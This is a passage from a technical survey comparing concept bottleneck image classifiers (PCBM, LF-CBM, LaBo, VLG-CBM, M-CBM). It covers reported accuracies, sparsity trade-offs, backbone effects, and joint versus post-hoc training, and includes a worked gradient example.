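| PCBM-h, labelled concepts | 170 / 170 | As PCBM, plus 1,024 unnamed | 87.1% | 68.0% |
| PCBM-h, CLIP concepts | 206 / 527 | As PCBM, plus 1,024 unnamed | 87.4% | 69.1% |
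| LF-CBM | 128 / 824 | 25–35 | 86.40% | 65.13% |
| LF-CBM, dense final layer | 128 / 824 | All | 87.50% | 67.93% |
| LaBo | 500 / 5,000 | All | 87.9% | 69.1% |

With the 170 labelled concepts, PCBM loses 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on CIFAR-100. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe PCBM as comparable to the original model on every dataset except CIFAR-100, which is generous given the CIFAR-10 result. Using CLIP concepts drawn from ConceptNet instead roughly halves both losses. PCBM-h comes within about two points of the linear classifier in every case, but its residual branch receives that classifier's whole input.

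Among the models without a residual branch, LaBo is the most accurate and uses the most concepts per class. Each class in its CIFAR-100 model has a weight on all 5,000 concepts, compared with about 30 in LF-CBM. When LF-CBM can also use all its concepts for each class, its accuracy is within 0.4 points of LaBo's on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, even though it has far fewer concepts in total. Much of the accuracy gap between the two methods is therefore due to sparsity.

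PCBM's final layer uses the same elastic-net mix as LF-CBM's, but its sparsity is harder to judge because Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the strength of the penalty instead of the number of nonzero weights. Before dividing by the number of classes and concepts, they set the strength to 2 for CIFAR-100 and 0.01 for CUB, so the CUB model may well be much less sparse.

Even the same number of weights per class can be a strict limit on one dataset and a loose one on another. With 25 weights per class, a CIFAR-10 class can use a fifth of LF-CBM's concepts and still count as sparse, while the same number is about 3% of the concepts on CIFAR-100 and 0.6% on ImageNet.

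### Two sets of figures for PCBM

The PCBM accuracies above come from the final version of the PCBM paper. Oikarinen and colleagues compare LF-CBM with a different set of PCBM accuracies, which they mark as reported and did not measure themselves.

| Dataset and concepts | PCBM as quoted for LF-CBM | PCBM, final paper | LF-CBM's lead, quoted | LF-CBM's lead, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, labelled | 70.5% | 77.7% | 15.9 | 8.7 |
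| CIFAR-100, labelled | 43.2% | 52.0% | 21.9 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 84.5% | 83.3% | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 56.0% | 60.0% | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| CUB, labelled | 59.6% | 58.8% | 14.7 | 15.5 |

The quoted figures probably come from an earlier version of the PCBM paper. Yang and colleagues give the same 84.5% and 56.0% in their comparison with LaBo and cite a 2022 workshop paper as the source. The final PCBM paper appeared after both comparisons were largely complete.

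LF-CBM is ahead in every row with either set of figures, but the size of its lead depends on the version. With labelled concepts on CIFAR, the lead is about 7 to 9 points smaller in the final figures. LaBo's lead over PCBM with CLIP concepts also falls on CIFAR-100, from 13.1 points to 9.1, but grows on CIFAR-10, from 3.4 to 4.6.

### CUB and the missing 15 points

On CUB, LF-CBM reaches 74.31% with concepts from GPT-3, while PCBM reaches 58.8% with the dataset's own expert vocabulary and human labels. Oikarinen and colleagues draw attention to this contrast, which looks like LF-CBM's clearest win over PCBM, but the two models' backbones are not equally good.

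| Model | Accuracy without a bottleneck | Concepts | Nonzero weights per class | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 61.2% | 112 | Sparse, no count given | 58.8% | 2.4 |
| PCBM-h | 61.2% | 112 | As PCBM, plus 512 unnamed | 61.0% | 0.2 |
| Sparse linear classifier | 76.70% | None | 25–35 | 75.96% | 0.74 |
| LF-CBM | 76.70% | 211 | 25–35 | 74.31% | 2.39 |
| LF-CBM, dense final layer | 76.70% | 211 | All 211 | 74.25% | 2.45 |

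Each bottleneck model is about 2.4 points less accurate than its backbone. The finished models differ by 15.5 points, nearly all of it because their backbones already differed by that much.

The difference between the backbones is odd, because both groups took a ResNet-18 trained on CUB from the same public collection, and Oikarinen and colleagues say they chose it to match PCBM's. Srivastava and colleagues later measured a ResNet-18 trained on CUB at 76.70%, and De Santis and colleagues measured one at 76.67%, so PCBM's 61.2% is the outlier. Different weights or a different way of resizing and cropping the photographs could explain it.

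The equal losses weaken the claim that GPT-3's concepts beat the expert ones on CUB, but they don't show that the two methods are equally good there, since losing 2.4 points from a weak classifier may be easier or harder than losing them from a strong one. A fair test would run both methods on the same backbone at the same level of sparsity.

### PCBM on scenes and skin lesions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested PCBM on three datasets outside the usual set. On COCO-Stuff, where the task is to detect 20 kinds of object, mean average precision fell from 0.770 to 0.741 with labelled concepts and to 0.755 with CLIP concepts.

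The two skin-lesion datasets used the same eight dermatological concepts. On HAM10000, where the task was to separate benign lesions from malignant ones, AUC fell only from 0.963 with the original model to 0.947 with PCBM, perhaps because dermatologists already have names for the features that distinguish the classes. On ISIC, a second collection used to test transfer, AUC fell from 0.821 to 0.736. That loss of 0.085 is hard to call a match, though Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that PCBM matches the original model on both datasets. Adding the residual branch raised the ISIC AUC to 0.801, but the standard error was 0.056 over ten runs, so the recovery is uncertain.

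### Places365 and ImageNet

Only Oikarinen and colleagues give an early comparison on the two large datasets, Places365 and ImageNet, because PCBM has no results on them. They use a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the backbone for both.

| Model | Concepts, Places365 / ImageNet | Nonzero weights per class | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | None | All 2,048 | 48.56% | 76.13% |
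| Sparse linear classifier | None | 25–35 | 38.46% | 74.35% |
| LF-CBM | 2,202 / 4,505 | 25–35 | 43.68% | 71.95% |
| LF-CBM, dense final layer | 2,202 / 4,505 | All | 48.25% | 74.09% |

LF-CBM's 43.68% on Places365 is best read against 48.56%, the most that an ordinary classifier got out of the same object-trained features.

The results vary little between runs. Over three training runs, LF-CBM's standard deviation was 0.05 points on ImageNet, 0.10 on Places365 and 0.29 on CUB, the largest of any dataset. Two-point differences between rows are therefore real for these models and datasets, though they may not hold for another backbone.

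### What the concepts cost and what sparsity costs

The dense version of LF-CBM lets us split the total accuracy loss in two. The step from the standard classifier to dense LF-CBM adds the concept layer, and the step from dense to sparse LF-CBM removes most of the final layer's weights. The last column shows the accuracy lost when a sparse layer is placed directly on the backbone's unnamed features. All figures are in percentage points.

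| Dataset | Lost to the concept layer | Lost to sparsity | Total loss | Lost to sparsity without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 2.40 | 5.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.17 | 2.80 | 4.97 | 11.76 |
| CUB | 2.45 | −0.06 | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Places365 | 0.31 | 4.57 | 4.88 | 10.10 |
| ImageNet | 2.04 | 2.14 | 4.18 | 1.78 |

On Places365, the concept layer barely lowers accuracy, and sparsity causes nearly all of the loss. That fits the earlier argument about dense layers, since 2,202 scores can preserve all 2,048 features regardless of which concepts the scores are named after. By the same argument, ImageNet's 4,505 concepts shouldn't lower accuracy either, but dense LF-CBM loses 2 points there. The most likely reasons are practical. The final layer has 4.5 million weights to fit, and the standard classifier has the advantage of a last layer trained together with the backbone.

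Sparsity does not reduce accuracy on CUB. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in the dense model, which has 42,200 weights but only about 5,900 training photographs.

The last column shows two groups of datasets. The backbones for CUB and ImageNet were trained on those same classes, so their features already line up with the classes and a few dozen features are enough. A sparse layer loses 6 to 12 points on CIFAR and Places365, where the features come from backbones that were not designed for the task (CLIP for CIFAR and an ImageNet model for Places365).

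LF-CBM does better than the sparse linear classifier on those three datasets, by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10, 6.8 on CIFAR-100 and 5.2 on Places365. GPT-3 generated the concepts for each dataset's classes, so each concept score tends to combine features that help distinguish those classes. The scores can't add information, because they come from the same embedding that the sparse classifier uses. On CUB and ImageNet, LF-CBM is 1.7 and 2.4 points worse. These results suggest that named concepts help a sparse layer when the backbone was trained on a different task, and lower its accuracy by about two points when the backbone was trained on the same task. This is more exact than the conclusion Oikarinen and colleagues draw from the similar accuracies, that the bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy.

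### LaBo with few training images and with all of them

Yang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on ViT-L/14, a much larger, transformer-based CLIP image encoder. They compared LaBo with a linear classifier on that encoder's features, using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 training images per class and then the full training set.

| Dataset | Model | Concepts | 1 image | 4 images | 16 images | All images |
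|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Linear classifier | None | 62.44% | 92.54% | 95.90% | 98.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | LaBo | 500 | 91.06% | 93.03% | 94.93% | 97.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | Linear classifier | None | 39.26% | 69.73% | 80.16% | 87.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | LaBo | 5,000 | 62.73% | 70.82% | 77.67% | 86.04% |
| CUB | Linear classifier | None | 47.69% | 72.82% | 83.74% | 84.54% |
| CUB | LaBo | 10,000 | 54.19% | 71.21% | 80.69% | 81.90% |
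| ImageNet | Linear classifier | None | 42.25% | 64.80% | 75.08% | 83.90% |
| ImageNet | LaBo | 50,000 | 51.09% | 62.94% | 72.60% | 83.97% |

With one training image per class, LaBo's accuracy is 6.5 to 29 points higher than the linear classifier's. The two are about level by four images, and after that the linear classifier is usually ahead. Averaged over all 11 of Yang and colleagues' datasets, LaBo scores 63.35% and the linear classifier 51.69% with one image per class. With all the training images, LaBo scores 85.72% and the linear classifier 87.38%.

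LaBo starts with text about every class, which CLIP can already match to pictures, while the linear classifier has to learn each class from a single photograph. The early lead therefore isn't evidence that bottlenecks in themselves learn faster, and it disappears where the text is poor. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, for which much of GPT-3's text described things no photograph shows, LaBo scored 82.05% with one image per class and the linear classifier 88.06%. This was the only one of the 11 datasets where LaBo started behind.

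LaBo's ImageNet accuracy of 83.97% is 12 points above LF-CBM's, but most of that gap comes from the encoder, since the linear classifier on the same encoder reaches 83.90%. The CUB results measure the encoder's effect directly. With ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP encoder, LaBo reached 71.8% and a linear classifier 75.5%. Switching to ViT-L/14 raised both by 9 or 10 points.

Yang and colleagues had no separate test set for ImageNet, so they report accuracy on the same 50,000 images they used to choose settings. This probably inflates both models' ImageNet accuracy slightly.

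LaBo can work with fewer concepts. Using all the training images, its average accuracy over 11 datasets was 85.71% with 50 concepts per class, 83.83% with five and 78.95% with one. These numbers count the concepts that LaBo selects for each class, which is a very different restriction from NEC. Every class still has a positive weight on the concepts selected for all the other classes, so one concept per class on CUB means 200 weights per class in the final layer.

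### The same methods with five weights per class

Srivastava and colleagues retrained the earlier methods at equal NEC, meaning the same average number of nonzero weights per class. LaBo has no setting for NEC, so they fitted a sparse final layer to its concept scores. They also included LM4CV, a 2023 method that learns a small number of vectors in CLIP's space and names each after the nearest phrase. In the table, the first figure is accuracy at NEC = 5, and the figure in brackets is average accuracy over six NEC levels from 5 to 30.

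| Backbone | Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | LM4CV | 53.72% (69.02%) | 14.64% (36.70%) | 3.63% (15.25%) | 3.77% (26.65%) |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | LaBo | 78.69% (82.05%) | 44.82% (55.18%) | 41.97% (59.27%) | 24.27% (45.53%) |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | LF-CBM | 84.05% (85.43%) | 56.52% (62.24%) | 31.35% (52.70%) | 52.88% (62.24%) |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | VLG-CBM | 88.55% (88.63%) | 65.73% (66.48%) | 60.38% (66.03%) | 59.74% (62.70%) |
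| ResNet trained on the same classes | LF-CBM | Not tested | Not tested | 53.51% (69.11%) | 60.30% (67.92%) |
| ResNet trained on the same classes | VLG-CBM | Not tested | Not tested | 75.79% (75.82%) | 73.15% (73.98%) |

On Places365, with the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, VLG-CBM reached about 41.8% accuracy at NEC = 5 and 42.5% on average. Its lead over the next best method at NEC = 5 was smallest on this dataset, at 4.27 points.

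LaBo's accuracy falls the most, from 69.1% on CIFAR-100 with all 5,000 concepts to 44.8% with five per class. The high accuracy in Yang and colleagues' own experiments therefore depended on adding up many weak signals, and a short list of LaBo's top concepts would leave out most of the decision. The five-concept limit is harsh because LaBo wasn't designed to be sparse, but it fairly tests whether a person could read its explanations.

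LM4CV's accuracy collapses partly because of how NEC is defined. Its final layer is dense, so it can only reach an NEC of 5 by using five concepts in total. It must then distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes with the same five concept scores, while a sparse method can use a different five for each class.

LF-CBM also loses more accuracy under sparsity than its published results suggest. On the backbones that Oikarinen and colleagues used, cutting the weights per class from about 30 to five lowers accuracy by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10, 8.6 on CIFAR-100, 11.7 on ImageNet and 20.8 on CUB. Going from 211 concepts to about 30 had not lowered accuracy on CUB, but five are too few for LF-CBM to tell similar birds, such as warblers, apart.

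VLG-CBM's accuracy barely changes with sparsity. On CUB it scores 75.79% with five weights and 75.82% averaged over all six sparsity levels, less than a point below the black-box classifier. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to better concept labels. However, De Santis and colleagues' nonsense phrases did about as well under the same labelling scheme, and one would also expect flat accuracy if a single score could already identify the species. VLG-CBM's results are therefore weak evidence about the value of its concepts, and the comparison between LF-CBM and LaBo is more informative.

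Accuracy also depends heavily on the backbone. In the table, VLG-CBM at NEC = 5 scores 15 points lower on CUB and 13 points lower on ImageNet with CLIP's ResNet-50 than with a network trained on the classes. These gaps are larger than most of those between methods.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested VLG-CBM on Waterbirds, a dataset of CUB birds pasted onto Places365 backgrounds. The bottleneck and the black-box classifier both scored 69.83%, down from 75.79% and 76.70% respectively on ordinary CUB images. Using named concepts did not noticeably change the model's sensitivity to unfamiliar backgrounds.

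### Results from 2026

De Santis and colleagues compared M-CBM with earlier methods, including the version of VLG-CBM that labels every concept on every image. They matched the methods by NCC (the number of concepts needed to cover 95% of a decision) instead of NEC. The black-box models were a ResNet-18 trained on CUB and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The first figure is for an NCC of 5, and the figure in brackets is the average over NCC levels from 5 to 30.

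| Method | Backbone | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | ResNet | 76.67% | 76.15% |
| LF-CBM | ResNet | 58.08% (71.09%) | 62.20% (69.08%) |
| DN-CBM | CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.21% (48.98%) | 46.71% (57.24%) |
| DN-CBM | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.12% (66.19%) | 60.23% (69.98%) |
| VLG-CBM, every concept on every image | ResNet | 69.12% (72.25%) | Too costly to run |
| M-CBM (278 concepts for CUB, 2,648 for ImageNet) | ResNet | 73.70% (74.18%) | 72.18% (73.64%) |

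M-CBM, which takes its concepts from the classifier's own features, loses 3 points of accuracy on CUB and 4 on ImageNet when about five concepts account for a decision (NCC = 5). At this setting, it is slightly more accurate on ImageNet than LF-CBM was with 35 weights per class and 4,505 concepts. When both methods are held to NCC = 5, M-CBM leads by 10 points on ImageNet and nearly 16 on CUB, but the lead shrinks quickly as more concepts are allowed per decision.

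These figures aren't directly comparable with those at NEC = 5, because NCC is a somewhat looser limit. LF-CBM gains 4.6 points on CUB and 1.9 on ImageNet from the change of measure alone. VLG-CBM's 73.15% on ImageNet at NEC = 5 is higher than M-CBM's 72.18%, but the two results use different sparsity measures and labels made in different ways.

DN-CBM's poor results are due partly to its concepts and partly to its backbone. De Santis and colleagues attribute them to the small number of general CLIP concepts available to each prediction. But DN-CBM also has to use CLIP as its backbone, while its competitors on CUB start from a network that has already learned the 200 species. VLG-CBM drops 15 points when it switches to CLIP, which gives some idea of how large this disadvantage is. With a larger CLIP encoder and looser sparsity, DN-CBM overtakes LF-CBM on ImageNet.

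ISIC2018, a skin-lesion dataset with seven classes, was harder for M-CBM. With 73 concepts and an NCC of 5, M-CBM scored 72.75%, compared with 79.37% for the black box and 61.44% for LF-CBM. Some classes are much rarer than others, so De Santis and colleagues also averaged the accuracy over classes. By that measure, M-CBM trailed the black box by 5.2 points instead of 6.6.

Xie and colleagues' two-level model reached a higher ImageNet accuracy, 75.5%. They compared it with LF-CBM at 25 to 35 weights per class, so the result doesn't show how accurate the model would be with five.

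*AnyBottle*, from October 2026, reduces the total number of concepts instead of the number per class. It also deals sensibly with the backbone problem by comparing each method with a black-box classifier on the same backbone. On average across six image datasets, it used 145 concepts and scored 0.4 points below its black box. Choosing the concepts at random widened that gap to 2.1 points. *AnyBottle* used fewer concepts than LF-CBM, DN-CBM and two other methods on all but one dataset.

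Most of the accuracy came from the first concepts. On three of the datasets, 27 or fewer concepts were enough to reach 90% of the model's own final accuracy. On skin lesions, reaching 90% took 135 concepts. DN-CBM came closer to the accuracy of its black-box model on that dataset, but it used about ten times as many concepts.

None of the six datasets is CIFAR, CUB, Places365 or the full ImageNet. Four are subsets of ImageNet with 10 to 20 classes, where a short list of concepts is easier to achieve. The largest task has 102 classes, all flowers, so the results don't show how many concepts the method would need for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

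## How post-hoc bottlenecks differ from jointly trained ones

Like Koh and colleagues' sequential models, PCBM and LF-CBM finish training the concept layer before fitting the final layer to its scores. Joint training adjusts all the layers at once, so the class loss can change the concept scores.

| Training | What the class loss can change | What the concept loss can change |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Backbone, concept layer, final layer | Backbone, concept layer |
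| Sequential | Final layer | Backbone, concept layer |
| LF-CBM | Final layer | Concept layer |
| PCBM | Final layer | Nothing, since SVMs or CLIP's text encoder supply the concept vectors |

Joint training doesn't require an unfrozen backbone. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, the gradients of both losses pass through the whole network on CUB, but the AwA2 models use precomputed embeddings. Surrogate labels don't require a frozen backbone either. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) say that such labels are typically used to fine-tune the backbone. They describe LF-CBM this way too, although Oikarinen and colleagues keep its backbone frozen. A comparison between a "post-hoc" and a "joint" model can therefore mix differences in whether the backbone is frozen, where the class loss's gradient stops,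 and where the concept labels come from.

### One step of joint training

Suppose a photograph shows a cardinal with its belly hidden behind a branch, so the label for "red belly" is 0. The model gives the concept a probability of 0.3, so the concept's score should fall. It gives the class "cardinal" a probability of 0.8. The final layer's weight on "red belly" is 1.5 for the cardinal and zero for every other species. λ is 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues chose for CUB.

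If both losses are cross-entropies, the derivative of the joint loss with respect to the score s_k of concept k is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = \lambda\,\big(\sigma(s_k) - c_k\big) \;+\; \sum_j w_{jk}\,\big(p_j - y_j\big)$$

Here σ(s_k) is the predicted probability of concept k, c_k is its label, and w_jk is the weight between class j and concept k. The predicted probability of class j is p_j, and y_j is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.

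The concept term is 0.01 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.003. The class term is 1.5 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.3, because the other classes have zero weight. The sum is −0.297, and since gradient descent moves against the derivative, training raises a score that should fall. With a step size of 1, the score would go from −0.847 to −0.550 and the concept's probability from 0.30 to 0.37. (Training actually changes the weights that produce the score, but it changes them in the direction that raises it.)

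In this example, the concept term would outweigh the class term only if λ exceeded 1. Although λ multiplies a sum over 112 concept losses, only one of them depends directly on the "red belly" score, so the sum doesn't strengthen the concept term here. At λ = 0.01, the concept term can't exceed 0.01 however wrong the score is, so the class term outweighs it until the model gives the cardinal a probability above 99.3%. Koh and colleagues also reweighted each concept's loss because absent concepts outnumber present ones, by about nine to one on average. Even a ninefold increase would raise the concept term only to 0.027.

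Passing probabilities instead of raw scores to the final layer multiplies the class term by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. This reduces it to −0.063, which is still 21 times the size of the concept term.

The same weights cause the opposite error on a scarlet tanager with a clearly visible red belly. If the model gives the cardinal class a probability of 0.1 on that photograph, the class term is 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which lowers a score that should be high. Over many images, the "red belly" score would measure how much a bird looks like a cardinal.

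A trained model will often have less conflict than this. "Red belly" would normally have positive weights for several red species, so the class loss and the concept labels would mostly push its score in the same direction. On CUB, the majority vote also gives every cardinal the same label, so the cardinal behind the branch would be labeled 1 for "red belly". Koh and colleagues' joint model got 3.1% of CUB's concept labels wrong, slightly fewer than the sequential model's 3.4%. On the knee x-rays, where labels vary between images with the same grade, the joint model's concept error was slightly higher with λ = 1 (0.543 against 0.527). With λ = 0.01, its scores matched the true concepts less well.

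Measurements of leakage support the view that a small λ is risky. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that leakage fell consistently as λ rose. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found that leakage was lowest, and roughly level, once λ passed a threshold that differed between kinds of model. At very high values of λ, class accuracy sometimes dropped, and in one set of models trained on pictures of 3D shapes, leakage rose well above its minimum. The usable range for λ therefore has to be found for each model, and choosing λ mainly by class accuracy may miss it.

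### The same photograph in a post-hoc bottleneck

In PCBM and LF-CBM, the "red belly" score for the hidden-belly photograph stays fixed while the final layer trains, so the class loss can change only the score's weight. The derivative for that weight is the class error times the score. If the score is again −0.847, the derivative is (0.8 − 1) × (−0.847) = 0.169, and a step size of 1 lowers the weight from 1.5 to 1.33. The "red belly" score then counts slightly less towards the cardinal class, which is sensible because a cardinal's belly may be hidden. Joint training can change the score as well as the weight.

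*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says sequential training reduces leakage for this reason. It doesn't eliminate leakage, though, because a concept score can reveal the class even if the class loss didn't influence it. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a dataset in which the only concept carried no information about the class. A classifier that used the concept's predicted probability still chose correctly between two classes 86% of the time, but its accuracy fell to chance when it was given only a yes-or-no prediction of the concept.

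The final layer can also rely on the wrong concepts even when the scores are reasonable. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, rebuilt PCBM on CUB. Among the images it classified correctly, the concept with the highest score was present in 85%, but the concept with the largest contribution, its score times its weight, was present in only 55%. This measure may be too harsh, because a negative score times a negative weight also gives a large contribution, and in that case the concept should be absent. Aysel and colleagues expect a traditional bottleneck with labels for each image to do better, but they didn't test one.

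### What a frozen backbone may lack

Freezing the backbone has its own drawback, because neither loss can then change what the embedding contains. If a cardinal with a visible belly and one with a hidden belly have nearly the same embedding, any linear concept layer with moderate weights will give them nearly the same score. Training a backbone only to name species does nothing to keep such images apart, but a concept loss that updates the backbone can separate them.

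Koh and colleagues found that linear classifiers, or linear probes, on networks trained without concept labels predicted concepts less accurately than bottlenecks did. On CUB, the probes had an error of 9% and the bottlenecks 3%, or about ten wrong concepts out of 112 per photograph instead of three or four. Most labels are 0, so a probe could keep its error low by rarely reporting a concept. The F1 score, which drops when concepts are missed, was also lower for the probes, at 0.77 compared with 0.92. On the knee x-rays, the error was 0.68 for the best probe and 0.53 for the bottlenecks.

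A linear layer evidently could not recover every concept from these networks, but the result is weaker evidence about the backbones people use now. On CUB, the probe read only the standard model's fully connected layer, which was apparently the narrow one with 112 numbers. PCBM and LF-CBM read embeddings of 512 to 2,048 numbers. The choice of layer can matter a good deal. On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues tried every ResNet block and the fully connected layers after them. The last ResNet block gave the best probe, and the layers closer to the output gave worse ones.

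A probe trained on a fully labelled dataset probably has an advantage over PCBM, which learns each concept from 100 images. *Concept Gradient* (2022) found that the accuracy of linear concept vectors on CUB never levelled off across the layers tested. Even in the last layer, where concepts should be easiest to separate, a linear function wasn't enough to predict them. The information may still have been there for a nonlinear concept layer to recover.

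Newer backbones may hold more of this information. Debole and colleagues report that VH-CBM, which uses frozen embeddings to extend a few human labels to other images, predicted concepts more accurately than bottlenecks with labels from vision-language models, even when only about 1% of the images had human labels. They argue that the arrangement of images in CLIP's embedding space is more reliable than CLIP's score for any one image and phrase. If so, a frozen embedding can hold a concept that CLIP's text scores miss.

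An experiment by Schmalwasser and colleagues separates the two problems more cleanly. Their images show simple shapes with known colours and textures, and the frozen backbone had learned to identify the same kinds of object in more crowded pictures. PCBM reached 100% concept accuracy with correct concept labels from the task's own images, while LF-CBM reached only 56% with labels from CLIP. When LF-CBM used the correct labels with a random 25% flipped, it reached 98%. The backbone had therefore encoded the concepts, and CLIP's labels caused LF-CBM's low accuracy. However, this is close to the best case for a frozen backbone, because its training had required it to distinguish those shapes, colours and textures.

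If a backbone doesn't encode a concept, a post-hoc method can only choose a different concept or backbone. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) found that average accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB dropped when the concepts came from a different image encoder than the backbone. This result favours taking concepts from the backbone's own features, as M-CBM does, over writing a concept list in advance.

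A frozen backbone also keeps any spurious correlations it has learned. Koh and colleagues pasted CUB's birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared against one kind of background in training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one. Because several species share each concept, the bottleneck models were trained on "black wing" against many backgrounds, which made the background less useful for predicting it.

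The joint model did not outperform the independent one here, which suggests that the improvement came from training the backbone on concepts and not from the class loss. PCBM and LF-CBM skip that training because they freeze the backbone. Their concept layers can learn to ignore a background only if the embedding keeps it separate from the bird. On Waterbirds, Srivastava and colleagues found that a bottleneck on a frozen backbone did no better than the black box, which fits this explanation, although their training images had ordinary backgrounds.

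### PCBM and joint training on the same backbone

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared PCBM with the joint objective on CUB. Both models used the same 112 concepts, the same frozen ResNet-18, and a linear final layer. For the joint model, they tried several learning rates, several penalties, and values of λ from 0.001 to 1.

| Model on the frozen ResNet-18 | Concept labels used | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
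| The network's own classifier | None | 61.2% |
| PCBM | 100 images per concept | 58.8% |
| PCBM-h | 100 images per concept | 61.0% |
| Bottleneck trained with the joint objective | All 112 concepts on every training image | 62.9% |

The joint model is 4.1 points ahead of PCBM, but this gap does not measure how much ordinary joint training would gain, because the backbone was frozen. In Koh and colleagues' CUB experiments, both losses trained all of Inception-v3, whereas here they could train only two linear layers on top of fixed features.

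We also can't tell what caused the differences in accuracy. The joint model had far more concept labels than PCBM and could also use the class labels to adjust its concept scores. A sequential model trained with all the concept labels on the same frozen backbone would have separated the effects of these two advantages, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't include one. They also compared only class accuracy, so we don't know whether the joint model's scores matched the concepts better than PCBM's did.

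The joint model's higher accuracy than the network's own classifier is also odd, since two linear layers can't represent anything that one can't. This is probably because Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the downloaded network as it was, while the joint model had new layers fitted to their version of the images, on which the network's own accuracy was unusually low.

In experiments that reduced the joint model's labels, it needed about 20 times as many as PCBM to reach similar accuracy. PCBM used 50 pairs of images for each of 112 concepts, which comes to 11,200 labels. Twenty times that is 224,000, enough to label 2,000 photographs for all 112 concepts.

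This ratio probably exaggerates PCBM's advantage. Yuksekgonul and colleagues count 11,200 annotations as 100 fully labelled images, so with PCBM's budget the joint model apparently trained on only 100 photographs. CUB has 200 species, so those photographs would have lacked at least half of them. PCBM's final layer, however, was trained on class labels for the whole training set. Reducing the joint model's concept labels therefore reduced its class labels too. If it had also trained on the remaining photographs, using only the class loss, it might have needed far fewer concept annotations.

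The count also leaves out CUB's majority vote, which gives all photographs of a species the same concept labels. Labelling every photograph therefore takes only 22,400 species-level entries, twice PCBM's 11,200 labels. Where concepts vary from image to image, photographs can't share labels this way, and PCBM saves real labelling work by needing only 100 labelled images per concept.

### Wrong labels and computing time

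Training a whole network on human labels also makes it depend on those labels being right. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped CUB's concept labels at random and trained bottlenecks with Koh and colleagues' architecture. Class accuracy fell from 74.3% to 50.4% with 20% of the labels flipped, and to 4.0% with 40% flipped. Concept accuracy fell much less, from 96.5% with clean labels to 85.4% in the worst case, but the damage was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. Accuracy on those concepts dropped to 39.6%, and they included the ones that mattered most for nearly every species. On AwA2, flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by only four points.

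Random errors in 25% of the labels had almost no effect on the linear concept layer in Schmalwasser and colleagues' experiment. This may be partly because a linear layer has far fewer weights with which to memorise wrong labels than a whole network does. The experiment also used shapes, which are much simpler than birds, so a direct comparison would need to test both models on the same images. Errors in surrogate labels are also rarely random. If CLIP makes the same mistake on every picture of water, the errors don't average out, and a linear layer will learn them.

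Post-hoc methods have a clearer advantage in computation. Joint training runs each image forwards and backwards through the backbone on every pass over the data. For CUB, Koh and colleagues searched over two learning rates, four schedules and two penalties, which gives up to 16 combinations per model for each value of λ. A post-hoc method can run each image through the backbone once, save the embedding and reuse it for every later fit. For ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the saved embeddings take up about 10 gigabytes. The drawback is that each image has only one fixed embedding, whereas Koh and colleagues could vary the crop and colours on each pass.

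### Which approach suits which task

| | Joint training | PCBM | LF-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human concept labels | Every training image | About 100 images per concept, or none with CLIP's text vectors | None |
| Source of concepts | The dataset's own labelled attributes | A labelled concept bank, or ConceptNet with CLIP | GPT-3 for the names, CLIP for the scores |
| Parts trained | Backbone, concept layer and final layer together | Concept vectors if there are example images, then the final layer | Concept layer, then the final layer |
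| If the backbone lacks a concept | Training can add it | The vector will be poor | The filter may delete the concept |
| Adding a concept later | Label every image and train the network again | Add example images or a phrase, then refit the final layer | Score one more phrase, train one more row, then refit the final layer |
| Computing cost | Repeated training of the whole network | One pass through the backbone, then small linear fits | One pass through the backbone and CLIP, then linear fits, in at most 20 hours on one older GPU |

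LF-CBM suits large collections of everyday photographs, where nobody will label thousands of concepts and CLIP recognises most of them. PCBM with example images is better when the concepts are specialised but few, such as eight signs of melanoma, and an expert can find 50 good pictures of each. Both also suit someone who wants to keep the features of an existing classifier. However, both explain the new bottleneck rather than the original classifier, because they replace the original final layer.

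Joint training makes sense when reliable labels exist for every image and class accuracy matters more than the exact meaning of the scores. If people are going to read or correct those scores, sequential training is probably safer. It still adapts the backbone to the concepts, but the class loss can't move a score away from its label. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, sequential training was about four points less accurate than joint training on CUB and did no worse on the knee x-rays.

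Labelling the concepts in a few hundred images is worthwhile before deciding whether to train the backbone for a new task. If a linear classifier trained on half of the images can predict the concepts in the other half from the frozen embedding, there is little reason to train the backbone. If neither a linear nor a nonlinear classifier can, better surrogate labels are unlikely to help, and the options are to fine-tune the backbone or find another.

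## Whether concept scores mean what their names say

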